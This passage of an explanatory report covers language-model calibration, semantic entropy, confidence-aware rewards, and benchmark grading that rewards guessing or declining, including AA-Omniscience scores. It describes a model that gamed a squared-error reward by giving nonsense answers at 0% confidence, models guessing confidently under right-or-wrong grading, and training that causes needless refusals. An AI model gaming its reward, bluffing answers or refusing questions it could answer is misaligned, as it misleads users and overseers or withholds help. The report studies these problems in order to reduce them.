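| Same year | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

The last rule is arguably the best for this question, because "1998" and the full date agree on the year. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, it gave both the year and the full date, and their method wrongly flagged its correct answer as unreliable. The stricter rule would be right for a question that asks for the exact day.

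Grouping the answers also adds computation. Each new answer must be compared with one member of every existing group, in both directions, so ten answers take 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
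|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with the sampled answers and examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The first three methods all used repeated samples, so the advantage of semantic entropy comes from how it uses them. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it could become more competitive in very capable models. The models in this test date from 2023, so the ranking may no longer hold.

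Like other measures of agreement, semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their results count such errors against the method, so its score on arbitrary errors alone must be higher than 0.790.

### Why training can make a model overconfident

A model's probabilities are usually better calibrated after the first stage of training than after reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed in 2023. Much of the change comes from the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how sure the model was.

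Suppose three answers to a question have a 40%, a 30% and a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives each answer with that probability. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model's average reward is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.34. Always giving the first answer would raise the average to 0.40. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is right only 40% of the time. Answer probability, answer frequency and semantic entropy then indicate more certainty than the evidence supports. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence percentage the model states, so it doesn't train the model to keep that percentage accurate.

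Poor calibration is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that chat models trained on human preferences seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two possible answers, that adjustment turns a probability of 95% into 76%. The researchers warn that more intensive training could distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature change can't fix.

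### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by changing the reward. Their model states a confidence *q* with each answer and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence costs 0.81.

If the answer's chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest when the stated probability *q* equals *p*. The average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This increases with *p*, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

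Without the *c* at the start of the formula, a model could earn the maximum reward of zero by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it did this, and its accuracy fell to zero. The logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining can fail even with the *c*. An answer with a 20% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 20% would earn −0.30 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model trained this way on an artificial guessing task stopped guessing, although the same reward didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

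For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text that contained all, half or none of the information needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
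| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other tests, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell, probably because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was very high throughout. Nearly all of the trained model's stated confidences were above 90%, and its AUROC was no better than chance.

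The new reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. A low ECE doesn't by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that is right 62.1% of the time could reach an ECE of zero by always stating 62.1% confidence. Its Brier score would then be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the trained model had learned to make this distinction.

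Changing the reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tried prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to do this analysis first, but its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

Results were weaker for a newer model, Qwen3 8B. After training with the new reward, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 after training with the right-or-wrong reward. On the other tests, its AUROC was 0.71 with the new reward and 0.62 with the right-or-wrong reward.

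The models' confidences also remained inconsistent. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On questions unlike those in training, they often added up to more, though less so with the new reward. Someone without an answer key can run this check by sampling several answers and adding up the confidences of the different ones.

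*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, correctness minus the Brier score, and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

### What recalibration can and cannot fix

A developer can also correct a model's confidences without changing the model. The developer tests it on questions with known answers and finds a function that turns its confidences into accurate ones. If answers with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the function maps 90% to 60%.

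As long as the function is increasing, it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. In the table of ten answers, a function that mapped 90% to 100% and 80% to 0% would make the second row perfect, because its ranking was already perfect. No function could improve the first row, where every answer has the same confidence. Recalibration also never changes an answer, so a model that names BMW as the maker of the B58 will still do so, but with lower confidence.

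*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applies temperature scaling to SimpleQA questions rewritten with four options. It chooses the temperature that gives the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions and uses it on another 1,000, noting that the AUROC does not change. The AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same only when the scaling acts on the confidence itself or when there are two options. With four, a new temperature can change how answers rank by confidence, which can change the AUROC. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.52, 0.48, 0 and 0 for one question, and 0.67, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11 for another. Doubling the temperature changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.45, so the second answer's confidence falls below the first's.

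### Errors made with high confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, since one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for more puzzling errors, in which a model is confident but wrong about a fact it can normally recall.

One study started with TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. The researchers then put an irrelevant introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, a student called Bob takes a test that rewards guessing. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first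 token and semantic entropy.

An answer counted as certain if it scored above the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of errors passed this threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Mistral 7B gave about a fifth of its errors a probability above 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth were above 0.9, which fits other evidence that later training makes models overconfident. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

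Some facts seem more likely than others to produce confident errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random selections of the same number of errors.

The 10–40% figure is a share of errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked with unusual prompts, one of which explicitly encourages guessing, and it covers only facts that small open models could recall. It doesn't apply to ordinary questions. It also isn't the chance that a confident answer is wrong, which depends on how many confident answers are right. But it shows that a single threshold on certainty will miss some errors even when the model has stored the right answer.

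*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "delusion" for any wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence, and reports that such answers tend to persist when the model is given evidence against them. Showing a model a correction may therefore work least well on the wrong answers it gives most confidently.

### Why a good checker can accept mostly wrong answers

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 100 candidate answers are right, it accepts 40 of the 50 right answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 80% of the answers it accepts are right. If only 10 of the 100 are right, it accepts 8 of the 10 right answers and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 8 of the 26 answers it accepts, or 31%, are right.

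In general, if a share *p* of the candidates are right, and the checker accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When this checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right increase by a factor of 80/20, or 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 become only 4 to 9. The *Inside-Out* set of distinct answers had about 60 wrong answers for every right one, so the odds would become 4 to 60, and only about 6% of the accepted answers would be right.

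The checker's AUROC is 0.80 in all three cases, about the same as the 0.79 for semantic entropy. It stays constant because AUROC measures how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. A method with an AUROC near 0.8 can therefore give a useful warning on easy questions but very little protection on hard ones.

Calibration, by contrast, depends on what share of the candidate answers are right. If the checker attaches "80% likely to be right" to every answer it accepts, the label is accurate when half of the candidates are right but far too high when only a tenth are. For the same reason, confidence calibrated on popular trivia will be too high on obscure facts, unless it also falls as the questions get harder.

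If only 10% of the candidate answers are right, a checker would have to be 81 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one for 90% of the accepted answers to be right. A checker that accepted 80% of the right answers could therefore accept no more than about 1% of the wrong ones.

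## Does declining to answer make a model more reliable?

If a model declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong, it becomes more reliable in the sense that a larger share of its answers are right. But declining adds no right answers, and it usually loses some. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never state a falsehood if it answered only what it could with a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use to most people. Whether a model should decline a question depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

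### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 90% chance of getting each of the first 40 right and a 23.3% chance on each of the other 60. If it answers them all, it gets on average 36 of the first group and 14 of the second right, or 50 right and 50 wrong overall.

If the model declines the 60 hard questions, it gives 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Accuracy among its answers rises from 50% to 90%. It makes 46 fewer errors, but it also gives 14 fewer right answers. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls from 100% to 40%.

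Declining improves accuracy only if the model declines wrong answers more often than right ones. A model that declined half of the 100 questions at random would give 25 right and 25 wrong answers, so its accuracy would still be 50%. With the checker described earlier, which accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the model would give 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an accuracy of 80%. How much declining can help therefore depends on how well the sources of confidence compared in the previous section separate right answers from wrong ones.

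### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

To make the model answer only above a confidence of *t*, a test can set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

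Kalai and colleagues call *t* a confidence target and propose stating it, along with the penalty, in the instructions for each question. They give a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence. The *Nature* version uses the correct value.

The two policies for the 100 questions score as follows:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 40 easy ones |
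|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | 0 |

Answering everything is better only if the penalty for errors is small or zero. The two policies tie at a target of 0.233, which is the chance of being right on a hard question. At a target of 0.9, the easy questions are exactly at the threshold, so answering them scores no higher than declining all 100 questions.

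A higher score under a penalty for wrong answers doesn't prove that a model can recognize its errors. At a penalty of 3, the model that declines half of the questions at random scores −50, compared with −100 for answering everything, although its answers are no more accurate. A published score should therefore appear with the model's accuracy and its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

A test can also give points for declining instead of deducting them for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should again guess only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, answering everything earns 50 points, while answering only the easy questions and declining the other 60 earns 36 + 60 × 0.75, or 81. The scores differ from those in the table, but any two policies rank in the same order.

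Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in exams for people. India's engineering entrance exam uses them, and the American SAT used to. Candidates know the penalty before they decide whether to guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this rule:

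1. Suppose a question has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which is right.
2. The probabilities of being right, added up over these answers, come to at least 1.
3. At least one answer must therefore have a probability above zero, so giving it earns more than zero on average.
4. Declining always earns exactly zero.

The argument holds even for a guess that is almost certainly wrong, such as a random date for an unknown birthday, because a tiny chance of earning a point is better than no chance.

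They examined ten influential tests to find out how common this grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the others were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer could score higher than an honest refusal.

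Humanity's Last Exam also reports whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this measure doesn't discourage guessing, because a model that answered every question incorrectly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

The survey covers tests that developers follow closely, many of which concern mathematics or programming rather than recall. It doesn't represent all tests. HELM as a whole includes hundreds, and in one on social bias, "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

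The proof also shows only which response earns the most points. Tests cause guessing only if developers train or choose their models to score well on them. That is plausible, since companies advertise these scores, but neither the proof nor the survey measures how strong the effect is. Right-or-wrong grading clearly doesn't force every developer to build a model that guesses. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the SimpleQA questions in 2024, and one of OpenAI's own models declined about half of them a year later.

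### Two small models from OpenAI

In OpenAI's September 2025 post about this research, Kalai and colleagues compare that model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one.

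Even so, neither model did well under confidence targets. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so both would have scored higher by declining every question. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was still wrong more often than right.

The comparison illustrates the problem with accuracy, but it is less useful for measuring the effect of declining, because OpenAI changed much more between the two models than how readily they say "I don't know". The newer model may also have recalled a different set of facts. A cleaner experiment would give the same model different instructions.

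### Stating the penalty in the question

In the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai and colleagues ran such an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then asked them again with a statement of how much credit the model would get for declining. The four versions of this statement corresponded to confidence targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

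The models declined more often at higher targets, but not often enough at 0.75 and 0.9, where all four had negative scores. A score is negative exactly when the share of attempted questions answered correctly is below the target. So when told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, each model was right less than 75% of the time it answered.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first; otherwise, it declines. Without a stated penalty, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the method scored higher than a single answer at every target.

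Declining earns nothing at a target of 0, so for that target the researchers changed the method to pick the better of the two answers when they disagreed. The improvement there therefore comes from choosing between two attempts, not from declining. The method also takes three requests instead of one, and the researchers did not adjust the comparison for this.

One objection to the proposal is that the right penalty varies from one question to the next. Making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, but overestimating how many people an elevator can carry could do a lot. Kalai and colleagues accept that any fixed targets will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating the target makes the grading fair because a model can then adapt to it.

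Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude, because a model can hedge, leave out a detail it is unsure of, or ask what the user means.

Stating the penalty also changes what the test measures. A high score requires the model to recall facts, estimate its chance of being right and follow an unusual instruction. People who use chatbots rarely say how bad a mistake would be, so good behavior under a stated penalty might not carry over to ordinary conversations. The experiment also doesn't show that companies would build different models if the grading changed. They may favor guessing for other reasons, such as users preferring a chatbot that always answers.

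Search reduces the need to decline but doesn't remove it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of Google's AI-written search summaries on SimpleQA. The startup Oumi, using its own AI model to check the answers, found 91% of them correct after Google switched to Gemini 3. Google disputes the study's methods, partly because SimpleQA contains errors. If the figure is roughly right, a system with web search still answers up to one in eleven of these questions incorrectly. Right-or-wrong grading also still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

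### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall and subtracts points for wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each model answers each question once, at temperature 0 for non-reasoning models and usually 0.6 for reasoning models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they haven't got worse. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

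The test has three main measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

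The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only wrong answers and declined questions. It is neither the share of all questions that the model gets wrong nor the chance that one of its answers is wrong. In the example with 100 questions, answering everything gives a hallucination rate of 50/50, or 100%. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would have the same rate. Declining the 60 hard questions reduces the rate to 4/64, or about 6%, and declining all 100 reduces it to zero.

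The table shows the accuracy and hallucination rate of four models. Figures with an asterisk are approximations calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 | 93%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 | 76%* |
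| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22%* | 49%* | 33 | 71%* |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37%* | 86%* | 20 | 61%* |

Among the current models, Claude Fable 5.1 recalls the most and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. For every 100 questions, Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable is better if errors do little harm, for example because the user will check every answer.

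Carbon's results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model answers wrongly. Carbon answers fewer than six in ten questions correctly, but only about one in twenty incorrectly.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, although Tom's Hardware calls another Google model, Carbon, the least likely to hallucinate. Argon is not among the three most accurate models that Artificial Analysis lists. Without knowing its accuracy, we can't tell whether the 4% reflects good judgment about what to decline or a habit of declining most questions.

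Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that developers raised their scores by training on the public ones.

The best models have improved considerably since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, when leading models scored only slightly above zero. Grok 4 was the most accurate at launch, but Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. There was a similar split in 2026. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 knew more than its competitors but admitted ignorance less often. The model was two points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave wrong answers to about 15 more questions in every 100.

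### How far grading has changed

AA-Omniscience counts towards the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company added it in version 4.0 and removed three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten tests in Kalai and colleagues' survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also lists AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality.

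In the current index, AA-Omniscience has a weight of 15%. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5. For the 100 questions in the example, answering everything would earn 5 points, all for accuracy. Answering only the 40 easy questions would earn 3.6 points for accuracy and 4.7 for the hallucination rate, or 8.3 in total. This part of the index therefore rewards a model for declining questions it would probably get wrong. It may reward declining too heavily, since a model that declined every question would also earn 5 points, the same as one that answered every question and got half of them right.

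This still falls short of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. They wanted existing tests to state a penalty for errors, because they expected a few separate tests of hallucination to have little influence. Most of the index still measures whether a model completes a task or gives the right answer. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up 10% of the index, and a model gets no credit on it for admitting that it doesn't know.

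### Setting a limit on errors in advance

A developer may want to promise that a model will give wrong answers to no more than, say, 5% of questions. Conformal abstention is a statistical method for choosing a confidence threshold that keeps such a promise. It works with any confidence score and doesn't require the score to be calibrated:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions the model will face.
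2. Record the model's answer and confidence for each.
3. For a possible threshold, count the questions that the model would answer wrongly with a confidence at or above it. Call this number *k*.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at or below the limit.
5. Answer new questions only when the confidence reaches the threshold.

With 1,000 questions and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 49, because 50/1,001 is just below 5% and 51/1,001 is above it. If no threshold meets the limit, the model declines every question.

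Adding 1 to *k* allows for the worst case, in which the model answers the new question wrongly. The threshold is therefore at least as strict as one chosen with all 1,001 answers known, which would let the model answer at most 5% of the questions wrongly. Because the new question is just like the 1,000 old ones, it is no more likely than any other to be among those answered wrongly, so the model has at most a 5% chance of answering it wrongly.

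This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model is asked, not just those it answers. In the example with 100 questions, answering only the 40 easy ones produces 4 errors, which is 4% of the questions but 10% of the answers. If a model answered only 8% of questions, more than half of its answers could be wrong without breaking a 5% limit. Guaranteeing the accuracy of the answers requires a different procedure, because that accuracy doesn't always rise with the threshold.

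The 5% limit is also an average over all questions. If a fifth of the questions concern obscure people, the model could answer 25% of those wrongly and still meet the limit, provided it answered all the others correctly or not at all. Someone who asked only about obscure people could then expect wrong answers to 25% of their questions.

The guarantee also does not make the model useful. If a model is right half the time and its confidence scores are unrelated to whether it is right, it can answer only about one question in ten while keeping wrong answers to 5% of all questions. Scores that better predict whether it is right let it answer more questions with the same number of errors.

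The guarantee fails when the new questions are unlike those used to set the threshold. If the model is right half the time, the checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones lets through wrong answers to 10% of the questions, which just meets a 10% limit. On harder questions, where the model is right only 10% of the time, the same threshold lets through wrong answers to 18%.

Easier questions can also push a model over a limit on wrong answers. If the model answers only questions it is 90% likely to get right, and the number of these rises from 40 to 80 in every 100, its wrong answers rise from 4 to 8 per 100 questions asked. That exceeds a 5% limit, even though the answers it gives are as accurate as before.

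A threshold set on popular trivia therefore may not work on SimpleQA, and one set on SimpleQA may not work on the questions people ask a chatbot. The developer has to collect new questions with verified answers whenever users' questions change or a new version of the model produces different answers or confidence scores.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold. Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, its average reward is 0.2 for answering and 0.5 for declining, so training makes it decline. If it gets a question right 80% of the time, training makes it answer.

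This reward fixes one threshold for every user. Damani and colleagues tested a more flexible reward in 2025, which is higher when the model's stated confidence is accurate. Their model always answers and gives its confidence as a percentage, so a developer can hide answers below 50% in a quiz app and below 95% in a medical one. But this filtering is only as reliable as the percentages, which were much less accurate on questions unlike those in training.

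Models can also become more willing to decline when developers train them to reason. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the company's o1 models declined more often than its GPT-4o models, and suggests that reasoning may help them recognize what they don't know. o1-mini was about as accurate as GPT-4o mini but gave far fewer wrong answers. Reasoning alone is not enough, though, because o4-mini also reasons and declined only 1% of questions.

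In a more recent case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the rate covers only the roughly 45% of responses that were not correct, this means about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. It isn't clear from these figures how Google achieved this, but a model can evidently give far fewer wrong answers while giving almost as many right ones.

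Training can also produce needless refusals, where the model declines a question it would have answered correctly. In the example with 100 questions, 14 of the 60 refusals are needless. No model can avoid all of them without knowing which of its guesses would be right, but a model that declines too readily makes more of them.

Ordinary test results don't show how many refusals are needless, because they don't include the answers the model withheld. One way to find out is to tell the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but became more accurate once the questions came with an explanation of how they would be scored. It had probably been withholding some right answers. Right answers to only about one in 25 of the questions it had declined would close the two-point gap.

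A reward for declining could also stop a model from learning to recall what it has stored. Yang and colleagues' right-or-wrong reward turned many rarely sampled right answers into the models' usual ones. With a reward of 0.5 for declining, a model would soon stop attempting questions it rarely got right, and training can't reinforce right answers the model no longer gives. Training for recall first and rewarding declining afterwards may work better. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since their reward gave no credit for "I don't know".

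A learned habit of declining also may not carry over well to new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their model's ability to predict its own success carried over only partly from trivia to other tasks. A model that learns from trivia when to decline could likewise guess on other subjects when it should decline, or refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

Refusals vary between samples too. Suppose a model declines a question 70% of the time and otherwise guesses. Someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one guess, and might trust it because the model gave a definite answer. A test that asks each question once would measure a 70% refusal rate on such questions, which overstates how well refusals protect a user who keeps asking.
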